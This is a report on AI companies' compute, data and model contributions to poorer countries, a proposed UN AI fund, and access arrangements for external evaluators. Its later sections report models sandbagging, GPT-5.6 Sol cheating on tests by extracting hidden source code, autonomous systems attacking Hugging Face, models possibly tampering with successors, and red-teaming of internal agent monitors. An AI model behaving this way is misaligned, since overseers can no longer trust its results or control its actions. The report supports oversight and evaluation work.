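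Some countries may also struggle to buy the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US rule that took effect in November, requires a licence to export advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, to stop buyers there from passing them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company may therefore find it easier to equip a data centre in Jakarta with GPUs than an Indonesian university would to buy them, which is a reason to offer compute credits in those five countries.

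The University of Cape Town will soon provide a practical test of local hardware. Its *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026) describes a GPU cluster for African researchers, part of a £58 million programme funded by the British and Canadian governments. The university is hiring four technical staff and installing solar panels, and researchers with unreliable internet will be able to send in a job and collect the results when they are next online. In March the university expected to have the cluster running within 12 months. It plans for about 100 active users in the first year and 300 by the end of the third. Its decade of running a large research cloud for astronomers and biologists gives it an advantage that most institutions lack.

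UNDP is also trying other suppliers. According to *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI* (Whitehead, 2026), UNDP signed a partnership in October with the GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators, and made access to compute in Africa the priority. Operators already own data centres and backup power in many places where cloud companies have neither.

A separate UNDP project deals with who controls the data. Many governments want sensitive records to stay inside the country, so credits for a data centre abroad are useless for those records. *UN agency tests alternative to major cloud giants* (Sabin, 2026) reported in August that UNDP would choose five countries to try AI applications built with the DFINITY Foundation, a Swiss-based organisation whose technology lets a government decide where to store its data and run its computing. One idea was to analyse medical scans from about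 200,000 patients while the health data stayed under government control. UNDP will judge the pilots on cost, ease of use and whether officials think the technology is worth expanding. Cost deserves particular attention because a government that moves its services to DFINITY's technology could find it as hard to leave as a commercial cloud.

### Language data and downloadable models

Companies can also contribute resources that don't run out. In September 2026, 60 organisations signed a joint commitment to make AI usable within five years for the 3.4 billion people whose languages current models handle badly. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the signatories, all members of the 2024 partnership. The OpenAI Foundation also signed, as did African and Indian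 language groups such as Masakhane and AI4Bharat.

The signatories plan to build shared language data under open licences, measure how well models perform, turn the data into working tools, and protect people's privacy and consent. An open licence lets anyone keep using a dataset after the donor loses interest, which cloud credits do not allow. Tests in more languages would also help fill the gap in safety evaluations outside English.

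So far the commitment is only a goal. The announcement gives no amounts, and the signatories will spend the next year working out their structure and governance. The 2024 partnership also promised more local data, with larger sums, but there is no public record that it delivered. The signatories could avoid a repeat by publishing what each has agreed to give, including how many hours of recorded speech and in which languages.

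Companies can also make a lasting contribution by publishing a model's weights. Anyone can then copy the weights, adapt them and run them on their own machines, and the company can't take the copies back. Okolo argues that small, good models released this way would help researchers in poorer countries sooner than data centres, which take years to build. She wants the US government to require American companies to export more such models. She notes that African researchers increasingly use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek because they cost less than American ones.

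Each additional download of a model costs the company almost nothing, although giving the model away may reduce its sales. Users still need some computing power to adapt the model, and more to run it for many people at once. A downloadable model and a modest compute credit are therefore worth more together than separately, because a researcher can use the credit to adapt the model to a local language and keep the result.

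### Whether compute is the bottleneck

Several development economists think compute is the wrong thing to ask for. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that poorer countries don't need to build giant general-purpose models and can gain more from what it calls "small AI", meaning cheap, single-task tools that work by text message or voice call, even on a basic phone. In an interview covered by Stan (2026) in *World Bank backs ‘small AI’ for developing countries*, Paschal Donohoe, the Bank's chief knowledge officer, gave the example of soil analysis for Indian farmers in their own language. He said India will never have enough agricultural scientists to visit every small farm.

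Many places also lack things more basic than GPUs. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* attributes slow adoption to weak electricity, internet connections, data, skills, management and institutions. Almost a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. Vilas Dhar, who runs the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, asked at the summit in India whether countries should put computing ahead of electricity for their own people.

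The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) also objects on financial grounds, pointing out that many of these governments are already deep in debt and often don't know what an AI industrial policy will cost. The think tank recommends that they concentrate on adoption, by governing better and making it easier for businesses to use AI.

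Somebody still has to adapt the small tools. The World Bank itself says that importing AI is not enough and that countries must fit it to their own languages, institutions and data. A team that wants a model to understand spoken Hausa needs recordings, people who know the language, and GPUs for days or weeks. If each experiment takes six days instead of 30 minutes, the team will try far fewer ideas. Saurabh Garg, the Indian official who led the summit's working group on sharing AI resources, said that most countries he consulted wanted a say in how AI develops as well as access to it. It is hard to gain that say by buying finished products.

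The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The case against compute is strong when a government is considering borrowing to build a national data centre, but much weaker when the proposal is 285 GPUs for a continent, particularly if someone else pays. Donated compute doesn't add to public debt, at least until the credits expire. Electricity and skills matter more than GPUs for most schools, clinics and small firms, but a lack of compute does hold back the few thousand people who adapt models for everyone else, and it is fairly cheap to fix.

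Regulators need even less compute. In the earlier example, a test of 10,000 questions through an API cost $300, so the $1 million that Anthropic offered in 2024 would have paid for more than 3,000 such tests. A small regulator is more likely to lack people who can write good questions in the local language, interpret the answers and make a company respond. Okolo wants donors to pay for training local auditors and regulators. The clearest example of such support in 2024 was a $1.2 million project to help countries in the Americas write AI policy, and the money was to come from the US government, not from the companies.

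## Pooling contributions and matching them to needs

Africa's AI Hub could negotiate for 1.5 million GPU-hours because Gitau had already estimated how many hours African developers needed. With most gifts, though, a company first decides what it can spare and then looks for someone to take it. A ministry that needs a lawyer who understands AI may therefore receive cloud credits instead.

The most detailed plan that starts from countries' needs is A/79/966, Secretary-General António Guterres's July 2025 response to the Global Digital Compact. It proposes sorting countries by how ready they are to use AI, pooling money in a fund for the least ready, and matching companies' offers with governments' requests. More than 20 countries have since offered centres for a network that could do some of this work, but no donor seems to have announced money for the fund.

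### Five tiers and a minimum

The United Nations document divides countries into five tiers of "AI maturity":

| Tier | A typical country | What it needs to move up |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI nascent | No workable AI strategy, few experts, unreliable power and internet, little usable data | A minimum of compute, data, skills and reusable models, plus a strategy and a national AI centre |
| 1: AI experimenters | Often a strategy, basic computing in universities or ministries, and pilots in health, schools or farming | More compute, and a few priority sectors where AI can prove useful |
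| 2: AI ready | A national data centre or similar, a strategy in operation, some start-ups | Larger infrastructure, money for start-ups, and laws on discrimination, privacy and accountability |
| 3: AI-enabled | AI in wide use, stable electricity, a skilled workforce | Advanced hardware and the ability to train large models |
| 4: AI developers | Builds its own large models and leads in research | Nothing basic, though it still gains from other countries' data and markets |

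The tiers are meant to show who should pay. In tiers 0 and 1, returns are usually too low to attract private investors, so Guterres suggested that taxpayers, foundations or aid agencies pay for a little local compute, supplemented by cloud services. Development loans become realistic in higher tiers, and companies in tier 4 can raise their own capital. Donated credits therefore fit best in the lowest two tiers, but a tier 0 country is by definition short of the electricity, internet connections and skilled people needed to use them.

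The tiers have no numerical thresholds, and a country can belong to more than one. Nigeria, for example, combines strong demand for compute with an unreliable power supply. The UN would need a rule for such cases before it used the tiers to allocate money, since a government near the boundary between two tiers would gain by looking less prepared than it is.

For tier 0, Guterres described a "minimum irreducible" capacity of skills, compute, data and models, together with a national strategy and some international collaboration. He expected it to be similar in scale everywhere at first. A country with this capacity could try out AI in public services, build its own data sets, give its engineers a reason to stay, and contribute usefully to talks on standards. Its officials could also write better rules, since regulators who can run a model themselves depend less on the seller's account of it.

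But the minimum includes no quantities, such as a number of GPU-hours or trained staff, so a company can't tell whether its offer would meet all of it or only a hundredth.

### A fund, a platform and a matching mechanism

The largest part of the proposal is a Global Fund for AI, with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. The fund would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years, and would close once it met its goals. By the UN's count, 92 member states are least developed countries, landlocked developing countries or small island states. If the fund divided its money equally among them, each would get between $11 million and $33 million.

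Compute would use little of that. At the illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour, Gitau's 2.5 million hours a year for all of Africa would cost $7.5 million. Most of the money would have to go to people, data, connections and electricity, and AI companies can supply only some of these in kind.

A steering committee of donors, UN bodies, representatives of the recipients and others would guide the fund's decisions. Independent experts would assess the projects. Small donors and civil society would give their views through an advisory group, "without undue preponderance of commercial interests". Governments and foundations would provide most of the money, and Guterres suggested a voluntary contribution from technology companies based on the value of their transactions.

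Another idea was to borrow against donors' promises, as Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, has done. Donor governments sign binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, investors buy bonds backed by those pledges, and Gavi spends the proceeds at once. The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the first five years it used them. Guterres thought the method would suit data centres, but it fits the buildings and power lines better than the chips, because a GPU bought in the first year would be obsolete long before the donors had finished paying for it.

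The second part would be a coordination platform, where funders would meet every quarter to compare their plans and agree on common measures of success. It would not distribute money. By 2025 there was some need for such a platform. An African summit had resolved to set up a $60 billion AI fund, but recent announcements may have left out 48 vulnerable countries in other regions, and several had no clear source of money.

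The third part is a matching mechanism for in-kind help. Companies would provide services "at cost or below market rates" and get access to new markets and skilled people in exchange.

The word "or" would let a company satisfy the terms without giving anything away. In the earlier worked example, running a machine costs the company 30 percent of the list price, and customers pay 60 percent. If the company charged a ministry 50 percent for a machine that would otherwise be idle, it would be charging less than the market price and still earning 20 cents on every dollar of list price. Even "at cost" could mean the electricity alone or include a share of what the chips cost to buy, so whoever runs the mechanism would have to choose a definition.

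What the company gets in return is even vaguer. Access to a market could mean an introduction to local universities or a promise of government contracts, which is worth far more. Access to talent could also conflict with the aim of keeping engineers at home, if the people a company trains then go to work for it abroad. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports that Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, told the Security Council in September 2026 that developing countries can't be reduced to "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". Offering companies customers in return for their contributions could reduce these countries to that role.

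### How a match would work

Guterres set conditions for matching but didn't specify a procedure or name a body to run the mechanism. Companies would help only governments that asked, and the help would have to fit the country's AI strategy and "shared normative commitments". In practice, the mechanism would need at least five steps: a request, an offer, a check against the strategy, delivery and an evaluation.

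Suppose a health ministry in a tier 0 country wants software that turns nurses' spoken notes into text in the local language. Its request might cover GPU time, recorded speech and an engineer for six months. To write that request, somebody in the ministry has to know roughly how much computing the job takes and whether an existing model would do. The poorest countries have the fewest such people, so a broker who waits for requests will hear mainly from tiers 1 and 2. A company could offer to draft the request, but it would probably ask for things it sells. The UN could more safely send someone to help, and Guterres suggested that the coordination platform could help governments work out what they need.

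Companies will tend to offer whatever costs them least, such as credits for idle machines rather than six months of an engineer's time. But the ministry needs the credits, the recordings and the engineer at the same time. If each has a 70 percent chance of arriving on time, independently of the others, there is only a 34 percent chance that all three will (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The broker could improve the odds by looking for a single donor or a group that will commit to the whole package. It could also ask the company not to activate the credits until the recordings and the engineer are in place.

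The check against the national strategy would be impossible in most of the countries that need help most. In 2024, 59 percent of UN member states and 84 percent of the least developed countries had no AI strategy. Many of the existing strategies had no clear plan for carrying them out. The programme for the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* scheduled the launch, on 21 September, of a "Blueprint" that guides a government from its first mandate to an adopted and costed strategy. Lesotho is the first country to use it, starting with the question of how to get compute when energy and water are scarce.

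Costing a strategy helps officials judge offers. Almost any offer would fit a strategy that only names health, farming and education as priorities. With a budget, officials can ask whether a gift replaces something they had planned to pay for or commits them to spending they hadn't planned.

Delivering compute credits involves the usual problems, such as quotas, expiry dates and rules against sending patients' records abroad. Before approving the match, a careful broker would also ask who will pay to run the software once the credits run out.

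Evaluation is the step most likely to be left out. Guterres wanted annual public reports and independent evaluations for the fund, and shared measures for the platform, but he included nothing similar for matching. Neither party has much reason to publicise a failure, because the ministry hopes for another gift and the company has already announced this one. Evaluation could still be cheap, since the company can report how much of the credit the ministry used, and the ministry can find out whether nurses still use the software a year later.

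Guterres gave the example of a German training programme for officials, where more than 87 percent of graduates had "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". That figure may be weak evidence of what the training achieved, because officials don't implement national strategies on their own, and a government that is already writing one is more likely to send people on the course.

### Medicines, tied aid and school software

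Donated medicines are the closest precedent because they also expire and are worth little to a recipient who didn't ask for them. In 1997, Berckmans and colleagues estimated in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that half or more of the medical supplies donated to Bosnia and Herzegovina between 1992 and 1996 were inappropriate. About 17,000 tonnes were useless, and disposing of them would have cost around $34 million.

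The World Health Organization and other agencies had by then issued guidelines for medicine donations, which they have since revised. Under the guidelines, donors should send only what the recipient has said it needs and agreed to accept. Medicines should normally have at least a year of shelf life left when they arrive. Donors should value them at the wholesale price of a generic equivalent rather than the brand price, and should normally pay for transport and storage.

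All of these rules would work for compute. A credit could run for at least a year from the day the recipient is ready to start, and the donor could state its value at the lowest price for an equivalent GPU. Unused credits do less harm than unused medicines because nobody has to destroy them, but they still take up officials' time.

A credit is also a form of tied aid, which the recipient has to spend on suppliers from the donor's country. Catrinus Jepma's 1991 review for the OECD is the usual source for the estimate that tying raises the cost of goods and services by 15 to 30 percent. At that rate, $1 million of tied aid buys what $770,000 to $870,000 would buy on the open market. Compute credits tie the recipient to one company rather than one country, so the loss could be larger.

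The comparison with tied aid fits public money best, because a government that ties its aid could have given the same sum without conditions. The AI fund should therefore be reluctant to spend donors' cash on credits from companies that also help run the fund.

UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, has experience with digital help in particular. Its Learning Passport, an online school platform that also works offline, grew out of a partnership with Microsoft and the University of Cambridge and runs on Microsoft's technology. UNICEF's country offices work with education ministries to fit the platform to the national curriculum. The matching mechanism would need this kind of brokering, which UNICEF can do because it already has staff in those countries. The arrangement doesn't remove lock-in, because a ministry that has put its lessons on the platform has a reason to stay with Microsoft's technology,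 regardless of who paid for it at first.

### The Oxford design principles

Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026), in *Financing the AI Triad*, looked for lessons in a wider set of cases. Their white paper for the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative compares nine international funds in health, climate, infrastructure and technology, and draws out five principles for financing AI in poorer countries:

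| Principle | What it would mean in practice |
|---|---|
| Governance | Independent reviewers assess proposals, and no contributor holds more than 20 percent of the votes |
| Predictable finance | Donors renew their pledges every three to five years, and the fund keeps a reserve to cover 12 months of spending |
| Measured outcomes | The fund uses a short list of indicators and revises them as evidence comes in |
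| Local ownership | Each country writes its own investment case, and outside money adds to domestic effort instead of replacing it |
| Integrity | The fund reports its finances in real time, carries out random audits, protects whistleblowers and has rules on conflicts of interest |

A 20 percent cap would stop one company from dominating the board, but four companies with similar interests could still hold 80 percent of the votes. The Global Environment Facility, one of the nine funds, handles this better by requiring decisions to have the support of both 60 percent of the countries and donors who provide 60 percent of the contributions. Under a rule like that, the companies couldn't outvote the recipients however much they gave.

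For compute, Velasco and colleagues also propose a 25 percent cap on any one vendor, competitive bidding and publication of contracts within 72 hours. Countries would receive credits in stages as they reached milestones in their investment case, which would keep credits from expiring while a ministry recruits staff. Public dashboards would show how much computing countries used, including the redemption rate.

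The vendor cap is harder to apply to gifts. It requires at least four suppliers, but only three of the eight companies in the 2024 partnership offered new credits, so a fund that applied the cap strictly would have had to refuse free computing. It makes more sense to apply the cap to what the fund buys, and to protect recipients of gifts by making sure they can move their data and models elsewhere.

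The white paper also warns of two ways funds go wrong, one of which is capture by companies that stand to profit. Its example is Gavi, where pharmaceutical companies sit on the board and, according to Velasco and colleagues, kept pricing data opaque. They add that in the first year of COVID-19 vaccination, more than 80 percent of Pfizer-BioNTech doses went through direct deals with rich countries, bypassing COVAX, the scheme for sharing vaccines worldwide. The pricing complaint is relevant to AI companies, but the direct deals are weak evidence of capture. Rich governments could pay more and ordered early, and they would probably have made the same deals with no drug company on the board.

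The other danger is dependence on a few donors. In Liberia, donors' chosen indicators displaced the country's own health targets. In one fundraising round of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, 50 donors provided 92 percent of the money. Because 50 is not a small number, the shares of the largest three or four would be more informative. An AI fund could easily depend on fewer donors, because so few companies have large amounts of compute to give.

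Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that "direct application to AI financing remains untested". They found no published research that systematically examines which kinds of financing build AI capacity in low-income countries. Their nine cases are also "flagship" funds, and judging whether the principles cause success would require knowing how many funds followed the same rules and failed. The individual rules are still sensible, and the proposed procedure includes a test in which a country receives 12 months of funding and reviewers assess the results before it receives the next instalment.

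### Where things stand in December 2026

In February 2026, Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion, the top of his earlier range (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). He said this was less than one percent of a single technology company's annual revenue, which is true if the company's revenue is above $300 billion. In July he told a conference in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). In November, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) listed the fund among the initiatives that the next Secretary-General will have to build on.

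None of these accounts mentions a pledge, and there seems to be no public record of one, though a donor may have promised money quietly. Guterres is about to leave office, and a cautious donor might well wait for his successor and for the fund's rules. At face value, the $2.4 billion that American companies pledged to the Genesis Mission in October would have met four-fifths of the target.

Politics makes pooling harder. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the consultations before July's Global Dialogue on AI Governance drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the Security Council that talks on AI must not "drift toward global governance"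 (quoted in NYU Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). American companies don't need their government's approval to give to a UN fund, but most of them also want government contracts, so they may hesitate to give without it.

Companies and governments also have other places to meet. The AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU helped to launch in July, brings together heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a separate initiative by the African Development Bank and UNDP that is starting in five countries. Each could do some good, but together they add to the duplication that the coordination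 platform was supposed to reduce.

The Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building is further along than the fund. By July, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for it. Under the 2025 plan, such centres would help make in-kind contributions from universities, companies and governments available, so the network is the obvious candidate to match contributions to needs. However, nominating a centre takes little effort and doesn't show that the centre has staff to handle requests or computing power to share.

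The Global Dialogue also produced an AI Dialogue Partnerships Hub, which the United Nations describes as a voluntary space to "mobilize and showcase" initiatives. Governments, companies and others submit entries and can update them through 2027, and the UN features a selection on the Dialogue's website. A ministry could use the hub to see who offers what, but it would then have to contact the company on its own.

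Matching doesn't have to wait for the $3 billion, since credits, training and engineers' time can go directly from contributor to recipient. The UN could start by publishing governments' requests next to the offers on the hub and asking each contributor how much of its help the recipient has used. The Dialogue's next session, in New York in May 2027, would be a good deadline for the first answers. It is the only further session the General Assembly has mandated so far.

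## Credits and model access for independent researchers and testers

Large tests of AI models are expensive, so free or cheap use of a model helps researchers and testers outside the AI companies. Some tests also need access that no customer can buy, such as a version of the model without its safeguards. Foundations increasingly pay for model use, but only the company can grant access that isn't for sale. It can therefore decide who tests its unreleased models, what the testers see and, under many agreements, what they publish.

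### What an evaluation costs

A simple test is cheap: the 10,000 API questions in the earlier example cost $300. Tests of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser, cost far more. This is because the software that runs an agent usually sends the model the whole record of its work at every step. If each step adds k tokens and the task takes n steps, the model reads k × n(n + 1)/2 tokens in total.

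If the model rereads all the earlier text at each step, an attempt with 200 steps of 1,000 tokens each uses about 20 million tokens. At the illustrative prices used earlier ($5 per million tokens sent to the model and $25 per million it writes), and if the model writes half of each step, one attempt costs about $103. Results vary between attempts, so testers repeat each task. Running a hundred tasks six times each would cost about $62,000. Many companies charge less for text the model has already read, and a 90 percent discount on that text would cut the bill to about $8,000.

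Real budgets are in the same range. In 2025, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compared nine models on nine sets of tasks. That is under $2 an attempt, so most of those tasks were probably much shorter than the one in the example. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant for the research group's "compute budget" from the foundation Coefficient Giving in July 2026. The grant would pay for about 10 agent tests like the one above at full price, or about 74 with the discount.

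Staff usually cost more than compute. In a 2025 appeal to donors, METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI, estimated that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026 (METR 2025). It then raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*. A tester that size can afford API use, unlike most university groups.

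Some experiments require infrastructure that few outside groups have. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes one such experiment, in which the company retrained gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, to find out how dangerous a criminal could make it. Instead of asking outside groups to repeat the experiment, OpenAI asked them to review its methods. It changed the final procedure in response to some of their comments and explained why it had rejected others. A review like this costs the tester much less than an experiment, but the tester has to trust that the company ran the experiment as described.

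### Levels of access

The lowest level of access is the public API. A tester needs only a payment card and can publish without asking the company. But many safety tests try to get harmful output, which the terms of service usually forbid, and the company can suspend the tester's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks companies to promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test in good faith.

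Higher usage limits can determine whether a test finishes in time, although they reveal nothing new about the model. The 600 attempts in the example involve about 12 billion tokens. They would take six weeks at 200,000 tokens a minute and about four days at 2 million. Outside testers have sometimes had less than a week with a model before its release.

Testers can measure a model's underlying abilities more fully when its safeguards are removed. If an ordinary model refuses to help with a biological weapon, the tester learns that the refusal worked, but not how much the model could have helped. That matters if somebody later finds a way around the refusal. OpenAI has given cybersecurity and biosafety testers models with and without safeguards for this purpose.

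The next level of access is to the model's reasoning and the logs of what it did. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and companies often hide the raw version from customers. The raw version can show that a model is sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly because it has recognised a test.

An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 combined several of these levels. METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more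 than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. It still concluded, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that the model couldn't fully automate AI research.

Access before release lets testers find problems while the company can still fix them. OpenAI wrote in its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that government institutes and private testers had examined early checkpoints of its o3 model (versions saved during training) as well as the final candidate. Testers usually have to agree to confidentiality in return for this access. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, the output of an unreleased model is confidential, and testers need written approval before they publish anything.

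When METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block any METR conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Because of this right, however, METR warned that its work "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

The highest level of access is for outside testers to work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model isn't enough. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testers can't see through an API. And a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.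 Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, cites an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose well before there was a final version to test.

Short visits have already let outside researchers run tests that they could not have run with only an API key. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that it and Redwood Research, another safety group, had also found new weaknesses in a similar exercise at OpenAI.

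Testers who hold special access have to protect it. In March 2026, attackers stole one of METR's API keys and used up a substantial amount of credits. Two months later, others probed its public systems for a way in. The key worked only for public models, and METR (2026) believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it increased its spending on security. A university lab that received an unreleased model for free would have to pay for similar security.

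### Credits and grants for researchers

Most researchers get at most the public API with somewhat higher limits, and the companies' programs for them are small. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for a year. That would pay for three of the simple $300 tests, or nine of the long agent attempts at full price. Anthropic also gives API credits to outside safety researchers. Its Fellows Program, which is closer to a temporary job, has offered about $15,000 a month for computing on top of a stipend.

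The AI Safety Fund gives cash rather than credits or model access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from those companies and several philanthropists. The fund's calls for proposals have covered biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents. Grantees can spend the money on testing any company's models, but it can't buy them access to unreleased ones. An outside non-profit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first, and the Forum itself took over in 2025 after Meridian closed.

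The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) channels company donations to researchers through a public agency, the US National Science Foundation, which launched a pilot in January 2024 to give academics computing power. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for work on safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. The pilot has supported hundreds of projects, but many of them use AI for medicine, climate research or other sciences, so the pledged amounts are a poor measure of how much help safety testers received.

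Britain's Alignment Project focuses on safety, and the AI Security Institute, not Amazon, chooses who gets the £5 million in AWS credits. The first round supported 60 projects in eight countries. Split equally, the credits would be worth about £83,000 per project at face value, roughly a hundred times OpenAI's $1,000. The AWS credits also support a different kind of research, because researchers can rent GPUs to run a model with downloadable weights, remove its safeguards and inspect its internal calculations without anyone's permission. However, the findings may not apply to the most advanced models, whose weights the companies keep secret.

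### Testing agreements with governments

A government can negotiate access that few private testers would get. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test models before release. Companies often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none. CAISI said at the time of the announcement that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

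The agreements are voluntary, and the center concentrates on threats to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that Chris Fall would be the center's new director. CAISI has published detailed evaluations of downloadable Chinese models but seems to have published much less about the unreleased American ones. The government may learn a lot from these tests, but other researchers can't build on unpublished results.

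By October 2026 companies had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge doesn't specify how much those evaluators may see.

### Embedded assessors

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same.

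On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun with six METR staff, who received company equipment and workspace. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require some redactions. It also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and narrower rights to publish.

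METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

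Two weeks earlier METR had published a review under older terms, which let Anthropic block the whole document. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reported that Anthropic made no redactions, but the reviewers had worked only from the company's internal Risk Report. A company has little to redact when testers see few of its secrets, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of a tester's independence.

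Anthropic defends the arrangement by arguing that some evidence would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators have to examine it on the public's behalf. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had already questioned how far the public can rely on evaluators in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argued that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make structured claims an auditor could simply verify. A financial auditor's signature is useful because accountants largely agree on how to check a set of books. AI evaluators have no such agreement, so other experts need to see the evidence to judge whether the evaluator got it right.

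OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lets all four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. The detailed terms differ:

| Host and assessor | Who chooses the questions | Limits on publication |
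|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | METR assesses risk, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic can redact non-public information but has no veto |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Apollo tests four agreed claims about whether models work against their developers | OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable; it has to confirm what staff say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
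| OpenAI: METR | METR sets its own priorities, but within one large training run | OpenAI's general terms on redaction and delay |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Transluce reviews selected OpenAI tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more access | Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Goodfire helps to monitor and debug training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

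The rule about staff conversations limits what Apollo can do with a tip. If an engineer tells one of its six assessors that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can look for proof in the records. If it finds none and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can't publish it, but it can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as an essential part of the four-month pilot.

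Transluce's limit is more serious, because Apollo expects some of the worst risks to come from models that never leave the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside management will read it. Transluce will also publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Its staff, whom OpenAI had to approve, will spend six weeks inside the company starting in early December. Transluce says its access is not "employee-level". It plans a broader assessment in early 2027, but the two sides haven't settled the details.

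Other researchers made the same complaint about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She said conversations with staff matter because "they tell you what you're missing." If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

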